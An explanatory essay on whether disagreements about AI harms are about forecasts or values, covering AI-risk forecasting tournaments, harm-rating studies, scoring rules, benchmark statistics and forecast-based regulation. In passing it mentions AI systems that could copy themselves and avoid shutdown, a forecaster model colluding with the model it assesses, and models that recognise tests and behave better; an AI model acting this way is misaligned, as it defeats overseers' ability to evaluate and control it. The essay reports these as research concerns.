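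One published comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can add safeguards as systems gradually improve. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually, whether good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

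The debate about relationships is different. It is the one relevant to the companion chatbot, and it resembles Ana and Ben's. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about the growing presence of AI in relationships because he considers real human contact preferable. He didn't contest the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda had measured, and the models classed every root of their disagreement as a value judgement.

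Value judgements make up 33.4% of the clashes in this debate and 29.6% of the roots, modestly more than their 25.6% share of the premises. The excess isn't statistically significant, because the comparison uses only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal claims are still the most common root. Many of the guests disagree about what companions do to people as well as about what a good relationship is.

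The guests also contradict one another less often about relationships, where the models found a real conflict in only 25.7% of the optimist–pessimist pairs, compared with 82.0% on existential risk. One speaker might say that AI companions comfort isolated people and another that they could displace human partners, and both could be right. If such speakers forecast each outcome separately, they would see that they had no factual disagreement.

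### What this method can miss

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk and jobs are mainly about what will happen and why. If they are right, better forecasts could narrow those disputes, which would support the case for separating prediction from value judgements. But their method could easily undercount disagreements about values.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred 42.5% of the value judgements from the rest of what the speaker said, assuming that the argument was meant to be coherent. A model that infers a missing value will probably choose one most people share, such as "mass unemployment is bad", and two speakers given the same value will appear to agree on it. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments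 faithfully, not whether two speakers disagreed about a value or a forecast.

Searching for contradictions also misses differences of degree. In the hospital example, the cautious and permissive groups differed elevenfold in how bad they thought the closure of an emergency department would be, but both would have told an interviewer that it would be terrible. LeCun and Yampolskiy could likewise differ over how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify without contradicting each other.

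The most serious problem for our question is that the method classifies what people say without identifying why they believe it. Suppose Ben expects chatbots to break up friendships because he finds simulated friendship distasteful. If he said on the podcast that chatbots break up friendships, the models would correctly classify this as a causal claim. A debate could consist entirely of causal claims and forecasts even if everyone's values had determined which ones they accepted. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

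Another of their results shows how hard it is to answer this question from interviews. Industry leaders were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. They may know more about the products, they may have money at stake, or pessimists may avoid running AI companies. The speakers are also prominent people invited by one interviewer, so the shares in the table may not hold for other people.

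### Two groups of forecasters who stayed apart

A more direct approach is to ask for probabilities. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration* that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In a forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts had been far more worried about extinction than *superforecasters*, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events.

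The organisers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

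All participants estimated the probability of the same outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, some for reasons that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three said they did so because the release of GPT-4 had made policy-makers and the public pay more attention to the risk.

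Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

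The researchers use two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael, to show how little their disagreement would shrink if they learned whether testers had found these abilities. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and Yael 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If testers didn't find them by 2030, Yael's forecast would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Given how likely the pair thought each outcome, the gap should shrink on average by about one point, or roughly 5%.

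Forecasters can even agree about an event and disagree about what it would mean. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims, one that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2%. The sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts at all. (The Institute has a related project that arranges such questions into trees of conditional forecasts.)

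Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups started with different views of how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that long theoretical arguments help much with prediction. The concerned group reasoned from the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. These disagreements are about evidence and precedent, and have no obvious connection to what a person values.

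Koçak and colleagues treat the project as independent support for their view that people who disagree about AI risk mostly don't disagree about morals. I think they overstate what the project shows.

The organisers chose people because their forecasts differed and asked them mainly for forecasts, so they were bound to find disagreement about forecasts. They did not choose the groups for opposed values, and Rosenberg and colleagues themselves list motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for the disagreement.

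The project is evidence against the hope that forecasters will agree once they set their values aside. The participants had a precise description of the outcome and eight weeks to discuss it, and their median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 160. Such lasting disagreement is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in one said it had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

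A gap this large may matter less for decisions than it seems. Several sceptics thought their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The decision threshold shows how this could be reasonable. Suppose the whole risk depended on one decision, whether to continue developing advanced AI. At 20%, anyone who thought the catastrophe more than 4 times as bad as the benefits were good should stop. At 0.12%, the threshold is about 832 times. The choice between the forecasts therefore changes the decision only for people whose ratio lies between 4 and 832. Someone who thought the catastrophe thousands of times as bad would stop on either forecast.

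### How the choice of outcome changes the gap

The same two groups also forecast other outcomes, and their forecasts for some of these were similar. The table gives median forecasts for events before 2100. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
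| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause human extinction by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People cause a large fall in human well-being by misusing AI | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The groups differ 600-fold on whether AI will intentionally wipe out humanity, but they hardly differ on whether powerful AI will exist. On a large fall in well-being through misuse, the sceptics are the more pessimistic group. This is some evidence against the idea that the concerned participants were just more anxious people, since anxious people would presumably have given higher figures for every disaster. (The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so a forecaster who expects extinction has less probability left for the others. But the concerned group's forecasts of extinction take up only about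 15 points, too few to explain a figure half the size of the sceptics'.)

The groups' forecasts were even closer for a broader set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%.

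Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a severe outcome before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Someone could therefore quote the project accurately to show either that experts are hopelessly divided (20% and 0.12%) or that they broadly agree (40% and 30%). The 40% and 30% figures are a poor guide to action because they combine extinction with widespread unhappiness and treat next year like the year 3000. Ana might think extinction incomparably worse than unhappiness, and Ben might care as much about people in 2900 as about people now. To apply those values, they would need a separate forecast for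 each outcome and period, and the two groups disagree most about those forecasts.

### Ordinary people rating harmfulness

The forecasters in this project were specialists, and nobody reported measuring their values. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of ordinary people. (Jing-Jing Li also led the work on SafetyAnalyst.) The researchers paid 100 people recruited through Prolific to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, which produced 15,000 ratings. The participants also answered questionnaires about their moral views, their empathy and the values that guided their lives, and gave details such as age, education and politics.

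To find requests that people would disagree about, the team had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from completely benign to plainly harmful. They then used a computer search to pick 150 that covered many kinds of harm, with most in the middle of the range. People disagreed most about requests of middling to high harmfulness. They also disagreed about a request to name the objects that the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

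Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Other things being equal, requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Ratings were higher from people who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often, and lower from participants who were male, liberal or more educated.

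Values may matter more than these results suggest, because the team deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to appalling. With that range, the requests were always going to explain more of the variation than the raters did. If all 150 had been borderline, the raters' share might have been much larger. Li and colleagues also found that some traits had small effects on how people responded to particular subjects. For example, people whose values leaned towards power and authority rather than concern for everyone's welfare gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children.

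The bigger obstacle is that participants scored each request according to their own values and judgement, without saying how likely harm was. The scale ran from 0, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example, to 100, with a request for help in trafficking children. Suppose two people each give a request a score of 30. One thinks there is a 60% chance of a harm that rates 50 out of 100 for severity, and the other thinks there is a 30% chance of a harm that rates 100. They disagree about both the facts and the values but give the same score. Different scores are just as hard to interpret, as with the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies.

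PluriHarms therefore shows that people with different backgrounds and values apply the word "harmful" somewhat differently, as critics who call harm a thick concept would expect. It doesn't show whether they would forecast different events. The earlier survey for SafetyAnalyst asked participants about likelihood, but they saw the machine's answer before giving their own.

### When disapproval changes what people expect

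Psychologists have found signs that values can affect people's beliefs about consequences. In 2013 Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto reported that, in both invented and real dilemmas, the more people thought an act wrong in itself, the less good and the more damage they expected it to do. This correlation alone proves little, because expecting damage is a good reason to disapprove of an act. So Liu and Ditto also gave people essays that argued capital punishment was right or wrong in itself and contained no information about its effects. The essays still changed readers' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

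If the same thing happens with chatbots, an essay arguing that simulated friendship is degrading could lead readers to expect more lost friendships without giving them any reason to. A reader who reasons this way avoids the discomfort of calling the chatbot morally wrong even though it helps people, because she no longer believes that it helps them.

Knowledge may not stop people's values from shaping the harms they forecast. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012 that Americans with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more danger in climate change than those with hierarchical and individualist values. The gap was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. Kahan's explanation is that people tend to adopt the beliefs of their group, and that knowledgeable people are better at defending those beliefs. Koçak and colleagues cite this study to support their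 warning that more information is unlikely to end a disagreement rooted in values.

But Kahan's participants rated how much risk climate change posed, and like ratings on the PluriHarms scale, theirs don't separate what people predict from how much they think it matters. An egalitarian and an individualist might expect the same rise in sea level but disagree about how bad it would be. The study was also a survey, so it can't show that values caused the difference in ratings. People with different values also read different newspapers and trust different scientists, which could explain the difference.

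Kurt Gray and colleagues (2014) studied how people judge offensive acts that the researchers had designed to be harmless. Participants tended to see victims anyway, especially when they had to answer quickly. They may have expected somebody to suffer, in which case their forecasts would be biased. Or they may have been using the idea of a victim to express disapproval, and asking about a specific injury would then remove the problem.

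John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Some of the original gap must have come from people supporting their side rather than reporting their beliefs. A forecaster with money at stake might similarly set aside her dislike of chatbots when she gives a probability, even if she wouldn't in an argument.

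### An experiment with opposed groups

None of these studies asked people with opposed values to forecast the same neutrally worded effects of an AI system. An experiment could do this with the companion chatbot. Researchers would select participants by their values before showing them any evidence, perhaps by asking whether it is a loss for a contented person to see fewer people and whether simulated friendship would be wrong even if it left everyone better off. People who answered like Ana would form one group, and people who answered like Ben would form the other.

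Everyone would read the same summary of past trials and then forecast the results of a new six-month trial. The researchers would randomly divide each group into three. One third would give the probability that typical users will "withdraw harmfully from other people". Another third would give the probability that users will spend, on average, at least two hours a week less with other people than similar non-users. The last third would answer this second question too, but the researchers would pay them for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payment if they report the probability they actually believe. The researchers could not pay for accuracy on the first question, because there is no agreed way to decide whether the predicted harm occurred.

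The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Question | People like Ana | People like Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withdraw harmfully", flat fee | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Two hours a week less, flat fee | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| Two hours a week less, paid for accuracy | 38% | 43% | 5 points |

In this case, most of the apparent disagreement would come from the word "harmfully", and some of the rest from people who weren't trying hard to be accurate. If the gap stayed near 30 points in every row, neutral wording would have done very little to reduce it, which would be a serious problem for people who defend separating harm prediction from value judgements.

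Participants should also forecast other outcomes. People like Ana might expect more relief from loneliness as well as less loss of company, which would suggest that approving of the chatbot makes all its effects look better. The researchers could also ask about something neither group has a moral view on, such as how many participants will buy a new phone during the trial. If people like Ben gave higher figures for that as well, they might just tend to give high estimates.

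Even if a gap remained after all this, it wouldn't prove that values were distorting anyone's forecast. People like Ben may have read more about the damage chatbots do, and one shared summary wouldn't cancel that out. To test whether disapproval itself changes forecasts, the researchers could use Liu and Ditto's method. They would take people with no settled view and give half of them an essay that argues simulated friendship is wrong in itself and doesn't mention its effects. If those readers then forecast a greater loss of company than the rest, disapproval would be the likely cause.

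Small gaps need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* points at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need about

$$n = 2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

people on each side, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of forecasts within a group. If $\sigma$ is 25 points, 11 people a side are enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but a gap of 5 points needs 392. With only 11 a side, the researchers would probably miss the smaller gap and might wrongly announce that the groups agreed.

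They should therefore decide beforehand how small a gap has to be to count as agreement. That depends on what people will do with the forecasts, so it can't be settled by statistics alone. If a group rejects the chatbot when the forecast for this outcome is above 40%, it would accept a forecast of 38% and reject one of 43%, so a gap of 5 points would change its decision. If its threshold is 60%, even a 12-point gap at these levels wouldn't. If a remaining gap does affect a decision, the consumer agency could recruit forecasters from both sides and publish both averages, so that Ben's group wouldn't have to rely on forecasters who all think like Ana.

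## Can forecasts of harm be scored against what happens?

If forecasters from Ana's side and Ben's side keep giving different probabilities, people can wait and see who is right. Weather services have checked their forecasts this way for decades. The method suits the companion chatbot fairly well, because a trial can show within six months how many users have stopped meeting friends. Forecasts of disasters are hard to check this way, because disasters are rare and a good forecast may lead somebody to prevent one.

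### Turning a worry into a question

The forecast "AI will help people make biological weapons" is too vague to score because it gives no date and doesn't say what would count as help. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things a forecast has to specify: the assumed action, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place or population, and the part the AI system must have played. Its example assumes that OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor.

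The deaths would be easier to establish than their cause. In a chatbot trial, the comparison group shows how many users would have stopped meeting friends anyway, but a single catastrophe has no comparison group. If the culprits could have found most of the same instructions in a library, officials would have to decide whether GPT-7 had still contributed "substantially". Officials who blamed the company might well answer differently from those who didn't. Naming the judges in advance would at least let forecasters predict their verdict, as they could with Ben's panel on companionship.

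### Combining two forecasts

Usually several forecasters answer the same question and someone combines their answers. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right way to combine them depends on where the probabilities came from. Averaging is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies, as with the two ways of extrapolating from two hours of chatting a day to 32 minutes, but wrong when each forecaster has separate evidence about the same event.

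Take two forecasters who both start from a 1% chance that criminals will use a new system to close a hospital's emergency department. Each then reads something alarming and moves to 4%. If they read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 4%. If they read different reports that are independent of each other (strictly, independent both if the harm will happen and if it won't), their odds multiply, with a correction so that the shared starting point counts only once:

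$$\left(\frac{0.04}{0.96}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 0.172$$

Odds of 0.172 correspond to a probability of about 15%. At 4%, only the cautious group would withhold the system, but at 15% both the cautious and permissive groups would. How much the forecasters' evidence overlaps is a factual question that they can often answer by comparing what they have read.

### Why honest forecasts score best

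The most common way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If *r* is the reported probability, the score is $(1-r)^2$ if the event occurs and $r^2$ if it doesn't. A forecast of 4% scores 0.9216 if the emergency department closes and 0.0016 if it stays open.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and wonders what to report. Her expected score is

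$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She can't change the second term on the right, because it doesn't contain *r*. The first term is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. The formula doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, so if Ana and Ben both believe there is a 40% chance of users losing two hours of company a week, they should both report 40%.

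Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, points out that one natural-looking score, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster thinks a harm has probability *p* and reports *r*, the expected distance is $p(1-r) + (1-p)r$, or $p + r(1-2p)$, which rises with *r* whenever *p* is below one half. She therefore minimizes her expected distance by reporting 0% for every harm she thinks less likely than not.

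Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by misreporting what they believe, but they may have other reasons to misreport it. A forecaster who cares more about chatbot users than about her score could report 3% when she believes 1.9%. By her own estimate, this adds only 0.000121 to an expected score of about 0.0186, where lower is better. The exaggeration would also be hard to detect. If 1.9% is correct, researchers would need about 1,700 independent forecasts of this kind to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that 3% is too high.

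### Which mistakes a scoring rule counts most

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules. Under all of them, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) explained why by connecting scores to decisions.

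A group with decision threshold *c* can go wrong by releasing a system that does harm or by withholding one that wouldn't have. Since $c = B/(B+L)$, the loss in units of $B+L$ is $1-c$ for the first mistake and $c$ for the second. Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. If the harm occurs after a forecast of *r*, the groups with thresholds above *r* have released the system by mistake. If it doesn't occur, the groups with thresholds up to *r* have withheld it by mistake. Adding up their losses gives

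$$\int_r^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^r c\,dc = \frac{r^2}{2}$$

which are the two halves of the Brier formula, each divided by two. The other common rule, the *logarithmic score*, is $-\ln r$ if the outcome occurs and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't. Its weights are proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%.

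The difference matters for rare harms. Imagine that Carla and Dev each assess the same 1,000 AI products. Serious harm results from 18 of the 900 fairly safe products and 50 of the 100 dangerous ones. Both can tell the two kinds apart, but Carla is overconfident about the safer products and Dev is too pessimistic about the dangerous ones. The last two rows show what each group would gain or lose by following each forecaster, in units of the benefit from one harmless release.

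| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 900 safer products | 0.1% | 2% |
| Forecast for the 100 dangerous products | 50% | 60% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0430 | 0.0436 |
| Average logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.160 |
| Cautious group (threshold 1%) | −900 | 0 |
| Permissive group (threshold 10%) | +720 | +720 |

Carla has the better Brier score, but Dev has the better logarithmic score. The cautious group would do far better with Dev, because Carla's forecasts would lead it to release all 900 safer products and suffer 18 harms, each of which it counts as 99 times the benefit of a harmless release. The permissive group would make the same decisions with either forecaster. A group with a threshold of 55% would do slightly better with Carla.

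Choosing a rule to rank forecasters, or to train a forecasting machine, therefore partly means choosing whose decisions matter. Levinstein draws a similar conclusion for a single person, whose best rule depends on the decisions she expects to face. This only partly supports critics of separation, since Carla and Dev still do best under either rule by reporting what they believe. But the rule affects which of them gets hired and which errors a forecaster with limited time will work hardest to remove.

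One response is to choose the weights openly. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical predictions, giving more weight to the thresholds that matter in the clinic. Another is to avoid choosing weights by plotting the forecaster's average loss at every threshold, which is called a *Murphy diagram*. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) recommends this diagram after assessing thunderstorm forecasts for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. A city that would cancel its fireworks at a 60% chance of a storm can look up the forecaster's average loss at 60%. The consumer agency could publish the same kind of diagram for its harm forecasters, and Ana's group and Ben's group could each look up the loss at the threshold it uses.

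### Near-term signs of distant harm

No score can help people choose between forecasters if the outcome is decades away. People can still look for near-term cruxes, as the two camps did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding them.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each which events would most change their estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened. The researchers then wrote 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. One asks whether AI systems will take over important decisions from people by 2030. The answer counts as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for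 over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

A good question has a real chance of changing the forecast. Say a forecaster gives a 10% chance that companion chatbots will leave most of their users without a close friend by 2040. One possible early sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. It would raise her forecast to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't, so on average it would move her forecast by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. A more dramatic sign might raise her forecast to 90%, but if it has only a 1% chance of appearing, it would move her forecast by about 1.6 points on average.

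McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate 13 of the new questions in roughly this way, along with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. For questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (*p* = .025). For questions with answers between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

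Even the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34% of the highest possible value. The test also measured how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, not whether the change would make them more accurate. A forecaster with a mistaken theory of AI risk could find a question highly informative and then revise their forecast in the wrong direction. The researchers propose checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but nobody can check the forecasts of extinction for decades.

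Near-term accuracy may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament, which had exposed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament's various fields were about equally accurate, so the first few years of results give very little indication of which group to believe about 2100.

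### Only one branch happens

Most useful forecasts of harm assume an action, such as releasing the companion chatbot. If the company withholds the chatbot, nobody finds out whether its users would have lost their friends. If it releases the gentler version instead, only the forecasts for that version can be scored.

This lets forecasters cheat. The argument that honesty gives the best Brier score depends on the forecaster being scored whatever she says. Suppose the company will release whichever version has the lower forecast of harm, and a forecaster is nearly certain about the gentler version but has no idea about the other. She can protect her record by exaggerating the danger of the version she doesn't understand, because the company will then withhold it and nobody will be able to check her forecast.

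Leaving part of the release decision to chance would remove the incentive to misreport forecasts. The company could release each version in a few randomly chosen towns, so that every forecast had a known chance of being scored. Dividing each score by that chance gives it the same expected value as if every forecast were scored, so forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe. Random release may be acceptable for a chatbot, but not for a system that might kill a million people.

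A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Imagine that half of all new systems are dangerous, with a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released, and the rest have a 1% chance. Companies test their systems and withhold 80% of the dangerous ones. Only one in six of the systems they release is then dangerous, so the probability of disaster given release is

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 10\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 1\% = 2.5\%$$

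A forecaster who said 2.5% would be well calibrated. But if a government concluded that releasing these systems carries a 2.5% risk and told companies to stop testing, the risk would be 5.5%. The 2.5% partly reflects the companies' reasons for releasing some systems and not others. To know what release itself would cause, the government needs a forecast for each kind of system, or one that assumes companies release everything.

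*The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a way to study this problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the two outcomes to measure what the decision caused. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world.

The other difficulty is that people act on forecasts, so the more useful a warning is, the less likely it is to be scored fairly. A forecaster might say that a system, released as it stands, has a 20% chance of leading to a hospital closure. In response, the company adds safeguards before releasing it, and no hospital closes. Strictly, nobody can score the forecast, because the company never released the system as it stood. If somebody scores it anyway, she gets a worse score (0.04) than a colleague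 who said 1% (0.0001), although her forecast may have been the better one and may have prevented a closure.

### What a clean test can establish

Evaluators can't wait for disasters, so they test models beforehand, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of requests with a rule for marking the replies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 79% rely mainly or only on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

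Yu and colleagues complain that researchers often call a failure rate a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, when it is only the share of one set of requests that went wrong. To estimate what will happen in use, evaluators also need to know how often people make such requests. Suppose two chatbots each give a bad reply to 2% of the messages about suicide in a benchmark, and each handles a million conversations a day. If suicide comes up in one in 1,000 conversations with the first, a companion chatbot, it will give 20 bad replies a day. If suicide comes up in one in 10,000 conversations with the second, an office assistant, it will give two. Neither figure measures how many people will come to harm. Evaluators would need to follow up the users to find that out.

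The team also sketches how to convert failure rates into money, and estimates an expected loss on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. This figure combines a forecast with a set of value weights, because somebody had to put a price on each harm.

For rare harms, the trouble starts before any of this, because a benchmark may contain no failures at all. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

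$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. A system that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even at one failure per million conversations, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would fail about once a day.

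Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that small benchmarks are informative about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones, and calculates where the boundary lies. In her examples, an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a certain failure rate or only half of it. If the evaluator thinks 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, seeing no failures in 520 trials lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only lowers it to about 44%. With 100,000 trials, seeing no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

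For such rare failures, Kaur suggests looking for other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Testers who search for weaknesses can do better than a fixed list of requests, provided that their methods succeed much more often on a dangerous model than on a safe one. If they can reproduce even one failure, they have shown that the model is capable of it, a possibility that no number of perfect results can rule out.

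This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the model hasn't just learned to pass the tests. Three million rewordings of one request, for example, are not independent trials. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

### From ability to outcome

A model that explains how to break into a hospital's computers may not make a break-in more likely, if the criminals could have managed without it or can't follow the instructions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring *uplift*, the difference a model makes to what people can do. In the experiments it proposes, some participants attempt a task with ordinary tools such as search engines, others use the model as well as those tools, and the model attempts the task alone.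 The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to attack a hospital, so they have to use safer tasks, and first show that performance on these predicts performance on similar tasks. Such experiments also take months, while new models appear much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past experiments to learn how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then estimating it for new models from their scores alone. This method is untested. They found that existing studies by AI companies were too small and inconsistent, and often lacked a control group.

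A ratio doesn't give a probability of harm. An uplift of 5 could mean that an attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 50%, or from 0.002% to 0.01%. A *quantitative risk model* fills in the other steps, such as how many people will try and how many will use the system. Suppose that 40 criminal groups a year try to shut down a hospital's emergency department, and that four of them would use a new AI system. Without it, each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. An experiment gives an uplift of 5, which raises the chance to 1%. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of the four groups succeeds is

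$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$$

compared with 0.8% if the same groups had to manage without the system. This is close to the 4% at which the cautious and permissive groups disagreed. But if all 40 groups used the system, the probability would be 33%, and both groups would want to withhold it. The number of attackers matters as much here as anything an experiment on the model could measure, and it is probably harder to find out. The advantage of a risk model is that people can see each assumption and check some of them separately, even if the disaster never happens. Police records might show how many groups tried last year.

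### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Abaluck proposes basing regulation on such forecasts. Many existing proposals restrict an AI model once tests show it has a dangerous ability. He worries that the tests may measure the wrong abilities, or that the dangerous moment may already have passed. Under his scheme, a government agency or its contractor would continually estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a company carries on as planned. If the probability passed a set level, the company would have to pause further development, and auditors would examine its work. It could resume once the estimated probability of disaster after resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

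The forecasters would be AI models with read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. They would run in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities and an explanation for the regulator. Abaluck suggests using several models from different developers, partly because a model might otherwise collude with the one it is assessing. He would also keep asking superforecasters, though less often, until the models proved as good.

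To prove their accuracy, AI forecasters would have to match human forecasters on events that happen often enough to score, such as new model releases, benchmark results of unreleased models, and security incidents short of a disaster. Abaluck also wants to know whether inside information makes the AI forecasters more accurate than superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions.

The scheme separates forecasts from values more clearly than the EU's Code does, because machines supply the probability and officials decide how much risk is too much. Abaluck says a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require action, but he leaves the exact threshold for separate analysis.

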